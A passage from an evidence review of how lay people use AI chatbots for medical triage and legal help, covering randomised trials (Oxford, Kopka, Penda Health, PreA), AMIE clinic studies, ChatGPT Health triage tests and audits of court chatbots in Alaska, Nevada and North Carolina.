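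Newer models are better at choosing a disposition. The six that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose an acceptable one about 80% of the time, though the cases differed from those in the Oxford trial and the scoring was more lenient. But progress has been uneven. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health product on the same 60 vignettes, without any users. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the product recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Such figures depend partly on how the tester asks for the answer, as the experiments with wording and answer formats showed.

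Judging by the Oxford figures, better medical knowledge alone might raise users' success rate only slightly above the control group's, which was at most 48%. If a new model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation but users still gave a correct final answer only half the time, their rate would rise to about 50%. To do much better, the model would also have to get users to adopt its correct suggestions more often, perhaps by naming one likely cause first and saying plainly what to do about it. Newer models may already do this, but only an experiment with people could confirm it.

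Few randomised experiments have tested AI advisers with members of the public. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found four studies of how well language models judge the urgency of care, but patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them. More recent randomised studies have often measured how people felt about a chatbot instead of whether they made better decisions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people with a health question tried two chatbots in random order and reported how satisfied they were. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians judged the conversations, but participants reported how prepared they felt. The enthusiasm of GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial is a reason to be careful with self-reported satisfaction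 and preparedness.

A repeat of the trial would also need to reconsider its control group. In 2024, few people saw an AI-written summary at the top of their search results. Today, many people in a control group using their ordinary sources would also read AI advice, so the trial would compare a chatbot with a mixture of websites and AI summaries.

### A symptom checker that improved decisions

Another randomised trial found that lay users could benefit from a dedicated symptom checker, but did not find this for a general chatbot. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recruited 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT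 or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. They earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work, plus €0.06 if their final choice was right.

| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases needing a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

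Ada alone solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%. Its users improved from 53.2% to 64.5%, about two-thirds of the gain they would have made by following its advice every time. The gap between Ada and its users was much smaller than the gap in the Oxford trial, which shows that people using a system don't inevitably do much worse than the system alone.

The conditions were easier than in ordinary use because participants didn't use either system themselves. The researchers entered the symptoms into Ada and pasted each complete case into ChatGPT with a request for advice, then showed participants the results screen. Participants therefore couldn't leave out any facts, and the experiment measured only what they did with the advice.

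ChatGPT's advice, more than people's willingness to follow it, may therefore explain why decisions didn't improve. After reading its answers, participants correctly chose self-care half as often as before, which is consistent with the earlier finding that chatbots of the period told nearly everyone to see a doctor. Participants also recognised more emergencies, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the percentages suggest that only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case. If the increase is real, there was a worthwhile trade-off that the overall figure doesn't show, because a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

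Most participants kept their first choice, including 73% of those who saw Ada's results and 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's. The trial also reported how often people switched after receiving correct advice, but these figures are hard to interpret. They include 170 Ada users who were wrong at first, while the accuracy figures imply only about 141.

Kopka and colleagues also asked 24 people to think aloud while using the two systems. People who already felt sure what to do said they wouldn't consult any system. Some of the others found a list of very different diagnoses overwhelming and decided to see a doctor quickly to end the uncertainty. One person had felt fairly sure that the problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Several liked Ada's estimates of how many people out of 100 with those symptoms had each condition, and wished ChatGPT had given them too.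 These estimates address the trouble Oxford's participants had in telling a likely suggestion from an unlikely one.

The Oxford participants tended to choose too little care, while the German ones often chose too much. The mix of cases may explain the difference. People seem to favour the middle options when unsure, which means too much care if most cases are minor and too little if many are serious.

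### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Several experiments have asked people how much they would trust an answer, without asking them to solve a problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

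They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a computer had written each answer and were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

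| Rating by participants | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors'. A high rating from lay users is therefore weak evidence that advice is safe to follow.

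The "inaccurate" answers include doubtful ones as well as wrong ones, because an answer fell into the low-accuracy group if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". The physicians also knew that a computer had written the answers, which may have lowered their scores. Six other physicians, who rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI answers as clearly less accurate than the doctors'. This supports the old suspicion of MYCIN's developers that experts are harsher when they know they are judging a machine. The evidence is not conclusive, because different physicians did the two sets of ratings and a few strict individuals could have produced the difference.

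In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues assigned labels to the answers at random. People trusted a high-accuracy AI answer more if the label attributed it to a doctor, but the label made no such difference to low-accuracy answers. The participants were imagining someone else's problem, and the researchers did not observe whether they would have followed the advice.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar contrast in a smaller comparison of newer chatbots. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three systems, while the lay people rated all three favourably, with little difference between them.

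These findings can be reconciled with the Oxford trial, where people failed to use correct suggestions. People who cannot tell good advice from bad may accept an inaccurate answer when it is the only one they see, and pick the wrong suggestion when they see several. Telling users to trust AI more would help when they are failing to use correct suggestions, but do harm when they are accepting inaccurate answers. An experiment should therefore record separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

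*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) studied bad advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The researchers asked 261 people one of three health questions with well-established answers, such as whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps lower back pain. One group had an ordinary page of search results. A second group also had an AI summary, and the researchers had instructed the model to give a wrong answer in it if anyone searched for a direct answer. A third group had the misleading summary plus a chatbot that coached them in checking sources but did not answer the question.

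The coaching chatbot didn't significantly improve people's answers or lead them to search more. Many engaged with it thoughtfully, but talking to it left them less time to look at other websites. The chatbot also couldn't see what they had searched for or read. Because the summaries were wrong by design, the experiment can't show how often a modern chatbot misleads its users. It suggests that a few minutes of coaching is not enough to protect people from misleading answers.

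### Willingness to act on legal advice

In law, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from British lawyers. They wrote 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property, based on questions from a Reddit forum. Three lawyers, each a specialist in one of these areas, answered the same questions as GPT-4o. Participants read all 18 cases, half with a lawyer's answer and half with GPT-4o's, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

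The first experiment had 100 participants. Half of them didn't know who had written each answer, and they gave the chatbot's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw the source above each answer and rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a second experiment, none of the 78 participants knew the source, and they again rated the chatbot's advice higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. In a third, 110 people tried to identify the author of each answer and did better than chance.

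The preference for the chatbot is small, about half a point or less on a nine-point scale. The researchers' own analysis also provides only weak evidence that knowing the source changes this preference. It is safer to conclude that people felt confident about acting on both kinds of advice, whether or not the source was labelled.

The experiments didn't measure whether the advice was right, so they can't show whether participants should have felt confident. In one case, a council has refused someone permission for a metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. The lawyer explains that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless special restrictions apply, such as those in a conservation area. The chatbot recommends complying with the council and looking for alternatives. Someone who followed the chatbot's advice might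 give up a fence they were entitled to build.

In another case, the client gives a garbled name for a law. The chatbot repeats the name and explains the supposed offence, while the lawyer works out which Act the client probably means. A lay reader has no obvious way to tell that the lawyer's answer is more careful, and may even find its corrections less reassuring. The lawyers' answers may differ from what a paying client would receive, because the lawyers worked unpaid, one of them co-wrote the study, and the researchers cut passages in which the lawyers restated the facts.

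Schneiders and colleagues measured stated confidence, which is only a small part of uptake. A participant can rate an answer 8 out of 9 without understanding what it tells them to do. Randomised experiments that measure legal or tax decisions seem scarce, and *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) states that there is no empirical evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice.

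The Oxford design would also work in law and tax. In law, researchers could ask participants what they would do next about the fence, and lawyers could agree beforehand on which steps were acceptable. Tax would be easier to score. Researchers could give participants an invented worker's payslips, receipts and family details, ask them to fill in a return with or without a chatbot's help, and compare it with one that specialists had completed from the same papers.

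## Medical advisers in real use

In the Oxford and German experiments, paid participants worked through somebody else's symptoms, whereas studies in clinics involve patients with their own problems. Patients use some of the tools in the clinic studies themselves, usually before an appointment. Other tools check or draft a clinician's work, and the patient never sees them. Only the tools that patients use provide direct evidence about lay users, but the best data on how patients fared come from a tool for clinicians.

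### Babylon and the symptom checkers

In June 2018 the British company Babylon Health announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying exam for general practitioners, where the average pass mark was 72%. In The Lancet, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) examined the company's supporting study and found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) write in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that evaluations of Babylon's system found uneven diagnostic accuracy, particularly in specialist fields. The system also operated without a clinician's supervision, which raised fears of misdiagnosis.

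The 2015 BMJ audit that introduced the 45 standard vignettes found that 23 other symptom checkers gave suitable advice on where to seek care 57% of the time. The researchers typed in the cases themselves, so the audit did not measure how well the software worked when the public used it. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* later adapted the same cases for ChatGPT.

### AMIE with actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Its developers first tested it with actors trained to play patients, a format that medical schools use for practical exams. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors, who also had to type, across 159 scenarios. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 quality measures, and the actors rated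 it higher on 25 of 26. Few doctors are used to consulting by text chat, so the format probably favoured AMIE.

In a later study with actors playing patients, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on managing disease. According to Google, AMIE matched the doctors in overall reasoning, and its plans were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

A test with actors is harder than one with written vignettes, because the system has to ask for the facts. But an actor has learned the case, knows which problem the consultation is about and isn't frightened by it.

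### AMIE in a clinic

Brodeur and colleagues then tested AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and told them which diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients fared better with AMIE than without it.

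The 100 patients were a small, selected group, as the practice had 1,452 urgent visits scheduled in those months. They had to have a single complaint, speak English as their main language and own a computer, not just a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Unlike actors following a script, two more people revealed mid-chat that they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their records. They dropped out because the real reason fell under one of the exclusions.

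A supervising doctor watched each of the 100 conversations by screen-sharing and never had to stop one for safety, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors spoke up three times, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date. They also talked to each patient after the chat and corrected any errors. Patients filled in their satisfaction surveys after that talk, so their ratings apply to AMIE with a doctor on hand.

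Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who also saw their doctor. It was among the first three for 73 patients and at the top for 55 (56%). These are good results for a system that couldn't examine anyone. But patients with no doctor to consult may tend to act on the first suggestion, in which case 56% is the relevant figure.

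The final diagnoses used to judge AMIE were also not fully independent of it. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit. Doctors who had had a chance to read AMIE's material completed 44 surveys, and in 57% of their answers they reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions as the diagnosis, that suggestion would have counted as correct even if it was wrong. AMIE was in fact somewhat more accurate for the patients without a confirming test, though this may be because self-limiting illnesses are easier to diagnose.

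Another expert panel compared AMIE with doctors, this time using real patients' records. Eight internists, all co-authors of the study, rated both sets of diagnoses and plans, which the researchers had put into the same format. The internists correctly guessed which were AMIE's 59% of the time, not clearly better than chance. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had examined the patients and could read AMIE's summary, so this was not a comparison with unaided doctors.

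AMIE's panel results therefore held up fairly well with real patients, though it no longer had the clear lead over doctors seen in the first actor study. On the questions that both groups answered, the clinicians rated the conversations higher than the patients did, but most patients still rated them favourably. A randomised trial is under way with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, as announced in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

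### PreA before a specialist consultation

PreA, a Chinese chatbot, has been tested in a randomised trial. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a general practitioner, so the specialist has no referral letter. PreA interviews the patient by voice or text and writes one, with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

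Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with local people to design the chatbot described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. In the first round of testing, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians from 11 provinces tried to find its faults. The second round used simulated users, including some with low health literacy. In response to the participants' feedback, the team limited the interview to eight to ten exchanges and simplified the language.

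The trial randomly assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients, and 111 specialists took part. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without. Specialists rated the referral's value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without.

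Staff help made no detectable difference. That is encouraging for lay users, because about two-thirds of the participants had no college education and more than a third had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. The time saving also appeared at every level of education and income.

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, considers the shorter consultations the most reliable of these results, because the times came from hospital and platform records. The patients knew whether they had used PreA. The specialists could tell too, because the control group's "referral" contained only age and sex, and almost any report would seem useful next to that. Basu also points out that some of the work moved from doctor to patient. Patients spent 3.51 minutes with PreA, which brought their total to 6.65 minutes, compared with 4.41 for the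 control group. Doctors spent about 24% less time per patient, even counting the 15 seconds they took to read each report.

PreA is one of the few systems that experts rated with both simulated and real patients. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Part of the report | PreA, simulated patients | PreA, real patients | Specialists' own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 4.73 | 2.93 |
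| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 4.49 | 2.49 |
| Tests | 4.23 | 4.55 | 3.28 |

The scores barely changed when real patients replaced simulated ones, so PreA shows that a system's answers don't always get worse in the field. But the figures for real patients leave out the few cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed. The specialists' notes scored badly partly because many were blank, and more than a quarter contained no diagnosis to compare with PreA's. An expert's opinion of a report is also a surrogate measure. As Basu notes, the trial didn't check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits and harm.

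Tao and colleagues credit PreA's design process. Before the trial, they compared PreA with a version further trained on recordings of local consultations, and experts rated that version's diagnoses at only 2.47. It had picked up the doctors' habits, including giving no diagnosis in 30% of cases. This is evidence against training on hurried consultations, but it doesn't show how much the local participants contributed, because the trial didn't test a version without their input.

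An overlapping group ran a second trial, of a primary care chatbot called P&P Care. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, 2,113 people had a consultation either with or without preparatory e-learning through the chatbot. Those who had the e-learning scored higher on health awareness, at 2.95 against 2.34. This outcome measured knowledge, so the trial tested the lessons more than the advice. An earlier pilot had revealed a problem that a panel could not have found by reading transcripts. According to *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the share of people who completed a consultation fell to 40% in places with poor internet connections, until engineers made a version that needed less data.

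### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its test

PreA and AMIE pass their findings to a doctor who is about to see the patient. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people who may not have an appointment. Millions of people use it, but its best-known evaluation did not include users.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the product on 60 clinician-written vignettes in 21 areas of medicine, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The product did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but it recommended too little care in 51.6% of responses to emergencies and too much in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent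 problems.

The 960 responses are less varied than they might appear, because each vignette received 16 of them. Those two percentages match 33 of 64 responses and 83 of 128, which would mean four emergencies and eight non-urgent problems. If so, the main finding shows that ChatGPT Health handled a few particular emergencies badly, including diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure, but it is weak evidence that the product would miss half of all emergencies.

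OpenAI responded that people are meant to use the product over several turns of conversation (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The researchers argued that a system that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026).

Both arguments have some merit. Follow-up questions are most useful when facts are missing, and these vignettes already contained them. In one case, the product's explanation described signs of early respiratory failure, but it still recommended waiting. It isn't clear that more questions would have fixed that. But the test asked for one of four set options, which may have separated the recommendation from the reasoning. A patient who reads that they may be going into respiratory failure might go to hospital whatever the final line recommends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three other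 models scored between 0% and 24% in one test when they had to pick a set option, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Averaged over all 60 original vignettes, however, results were similar for the two formats. The retest didn't include ChatGPT Health, and no patients took part.

The researchers also assume that errors only accumulate. A real patient can tell that they are struggling to breathe and may have a relative who insists on calling an ambulance. Relatives can also do harm. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that ChatGPT Health was susceptible to social anchoring, meaning that other people's opinions of the problem could sway it. They report that OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, tended to err towards caution. This is a poor guide to how the public would fare with it,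 since a physician can overrule needless alarm more easily than a patient can.

### Penda Health's tool for clinicians

The most informative comparison of expert ratings with patients' outcomes comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Patients do not see the tool.

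*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

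The raters often disagreed. Their kappa for whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, not much above the 0.18 for MYCIN's judges. Random disagreement affects both groups, so it can't explain why officers with AI Consult did better, but differences in their notes might. By the end, officers with the tool wrote about 600 characters per note, against 490 for those without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. A rater reading a short note can't tell whether the officer forgot to ask a question or forgot to write down the answer.

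GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be because AI Consult is itself a language model that assesses notes, so officers had in effect practised meeting the standards of a similar model.

Penda also telephoned patients after eight days, but only about 39% answered. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if they had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been content to leave with a drug they didn't need, so their behaviour is a doubtful measure of quality too.

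A smaller trial, designed to measure patients' outcomes, followed within weeks. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from what had happened to each patient. The table compares the two studies. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

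| Measure | Judged by | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error (2025 study) | Physicians reading notes | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment error (2025 study) | Physicians reading notes | 57% | 50% |
| Not feeling better (2025 study) | Patients, by telephone | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure (later trial) | Experts reviewing events | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Death or hospital admission (later trial) | Records of serious events | 0.4% | 0.3% |

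Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, but few patients reported that they hadn't improved. Most patients in these visits had infections or other common complaints that usually clear up, so a patient can recover even when a rater is right that the prescription was poor.

In the later trial, experts again preferred the work of officers who had the tool. In the 2,000 sets of notes they reviewed, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failure did not differ significantly. The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, while the odds after adjustment for clinic and officer were 23% lower, with a margin of error that included no effect. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were unevenly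 spread across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The notes scored higher on the experts' scale, but the trial found no clear improvement in several of the most important decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics and whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of the groups were small.

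The experts' ratings may still have been right. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. There were 94 in the control group, so preventing a tenth of them would mean about nine fewer, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14 between groups of this size. Agweyu and colleagues report that reliable results on rare events would need more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks may also be too short. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her detect an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The benefit of finding such a defect might not appear for months.

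Another possible reason is that officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts judged 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Penda had already met this problem with the first version of AI Consult, which officers had to click a button to consult and used in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but in its first month officers with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as officers who couldn't see them. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The later trial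 added no incentives to use the tool, which may have made the tool's effect smaller but closer to that of an ordinary deployment.

### Drafted replies to patients' messages

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the panel preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of doctors on Reddit. This result suggested that a chatbot could draft replies to patients' messages for a clinician to correct and send. American hospitals began to try this in 2023.

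In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks. On average, the clinicians used the AI drafts for 20% of their replies. The time they spent on messages didn't change during the pilot, but they reported less burden and exhaustion. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied 122 physicians at the University of California San Diego. AI drafts were associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, and replying took as long as before.

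A clinician has to check a draft against the patient's records, and that can take as long as writing two sentences from scratch. Panels that compare finished answers don't assess this work. These studies measured clinicians' time and opinions, so they don't show whether patients understood the longer replies better or acted on them. A randomised trial in which AI helped answer prostate cancer patients' questions before surgery did measure the patients' anxiety. The ASCO Post reports that in an exploratory analysis, AI help reduced anxiety even without a physician's consultation. The trial's researchers still plan to redirect unsuitable questions to physicians.

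### Where results held up

AMIE and PreA have the best results among the tools that patients use. Both lead the interview, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention. AMIE keeps asking questions until it has filled the gaps it identified, then reads its understanding back to the patient, who can correct it. This should reduce how much information is lost at the start of a consultation, although neither study compared an interview with an ordinary chatbot.

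AMIE's patients also see a doctor within days, and PreA's saw a specialist straight afterwards. They therefore don't have to decide for themselves which of a chatbot's suggestions is right, even when AMIE gives seven. That was the step at which the Oxford participants' results suffered most. The success of these tools is good evidence for using chatbots to prepare for an appointment, but much weaker evidence for using them to decide whether to make one.

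Penda and the Chinese teams also kept changing their tools after watching people use them. Slow software, a button that users had no time to click and a weak internet connection reduced the benefit of advice that experts had approved. Penda's results improved after it fixed such problems, but it changed the software and began coaching at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

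The outcome measured matters at least as much as the design of the tool. The tools still did well on consultation length, patient satisfaction and experts' opinions of the records, all of which improve quickly with a better history or a fuller note. The Penda trial, which followed patients' health most closely, found no clear benefit. PreA might have had the same result if its researchers had followed patients for two weeks. None of these studies followed people who consulted a chatbot at home and used its advice to decide whether to see a doctor.

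## Legal advisers in real use

Courts and charities have offered the public legal chatbots since at least 2023, but few studies seem to have followed users to the end of a dispute, as the Penda trial followed patients. Researchers have mostly read transcripts of the chatbots' answers or searched court records for lawsuits that look AI-written. Neither source includes both the advice a person received and the result of their dispute.

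### Alaska's probate assistant

Probate is the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Alaska's courts wanted a chatbot to guide people through it much as their family law helpline staff do by phone. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) with a grant from the National Center for State Courts. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the team planned to take three months but needed well over a year.

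AVA's developers also reviewed it. They asked the chatbot 91 questions they had written about probate and judged the accuracy and clarity of its answers. LawDroid then adjusted the system, and the team tested it again, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The tests exposed serious errors. AVA's designers had restricted it to the courts' own material, but when asked where to find legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, a state that has no law school. People who tried an early version also disliked its condolences, because they were already hearing condolences from everyone else in their lives. A lawyer checking the answers for accuracy might not have objected to the condolences.

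Many of the questions in the long version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) sound like things the public would type. One is "Does he need to be dead before I can have his house." Another is just "My husband hits me." In two, the user asks the chatbot to represent them in court. Marking all the answers by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16. The short version keeps a question about a brother who may have forced his mother to sign her will, but it has none about violence at home or about the chatbot acting as a lawyer. It does have separate questions about which bills and which creditors to pay first.

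The team chose the 16 to include questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated ones, and basic ones that people might ask often. Like the library of old cases that MYCIN's developers recommended, the list can catch the return of an old mistake but is a weak measure of accuracy. A chatbot that gives a bad answer to 17% of questions still has about a 5% chance of passing 16 in a row:

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

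With 91 questions, the same reasoning would rule out error rates above about 3%. Both figures assume that the questions are a random sample of what users ask, but neither list is one. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, told NBC News that a project like this needs to be 100% accurate.

AVA opened to the public in January 2026 with a smaller role than Marz had hoped for, because the team was no longer confident that a chatbot could do the work of a human helper. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users that the chatbot can't advise them what to do in their case, and to check its answers against the web pages it links to. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves the final check to the person least able to make it, because someone who can find an error by reading the court's pages could probably have managed without the chatbot.

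The court keeps transcripts and may let an outside organisation audit them and publish the results. No such audit seems to have appeared yet, so the evidence on AVA is mainly about testing before release.

### Audits in Nevada and North Carolina

In June 2024, Nevada's courts launched a chatbot for people handling family law cases without a lawyer. According to Nevada Lawyer (2025), 2,800 people had used it in more than 4,000 sessions by September. In spring 2026, a class at Duke University's law school examined the chatbot in a project with the state's Administrative Office of the Courts (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, 2026).

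The class rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 real sessions on a five-point scale. The top grade, "helpful and actionable", required a correct answer with a next step the user could take. The bottom grade, "harmful", was for wrong or misleading answers that might hurt someone who followed them. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46% of the answers earned the top grade and 1% the bottom one.

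The 46% is not an accuracy rate, because a correct answer with no next step would miss the top grade. Thomson Reuters reports a 99% accuracy rate in legal conversations for another chatbot, apparently British Columbia's Beagle+, after repeated testing and correction. Nevada's chatbot could also score 99% if only harmful answers counted as failures. Without a pre-release score on the same scale, the audit can't show whether the chatbot did worse with the public than its makers expected.

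One harmful answer in 100 may still be too many. At its early rate of at least 1,000 sessions a month, the chatbot would give about ten harmful answers a month, and some of its users are dealing with child custody or violence. The audit recommended making the chatbot better at recognising dangerous situations and at sending people to the emergency services or child protection. Keith Porcaro, who teaches the class, says he isn't sure anyone has found the right balance between the many people such a tool helps and the few it harms. The actual harm could be smaller or larger than the ratings suggest, because the class couldn't see who followed the advice.

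Porcaro's students at Duke had earlier audited LIA, a chatbot from Legal Aid of North Carolina, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes. Staff, clients and Vanderbilt University law students tested LIA before its launch in July 2024 (Legal Aid of North Carolina, *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview*, 2025). The Duke students then studied LIA's first six months of real sessions and recommended improvements, so an audit can still be useful after clients have tested a chatbot.

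LIA replies "I don't know" when a question falls outside its approved material. This protects users from invented law, but it also means LIA answers fewer questions, and Legal Aid of North Carolina accepts that this may frustrate people. Users can give each answer up to five stars. Messages that aren't legal questions, such as one from a person who felt overwhelmed by their case, often get sympathetic replies and high ratings. Such replies may be kind to someone under strain, but they mean the ratings partly reflect how comforting users find LIA.

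Even the amount of use is uncertain. The overview, last updated in June 2025, reports more than 15,000 conversations since the launch, while Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) later reported more than 50,000 in the first year. The two sources may define a conversation differently.

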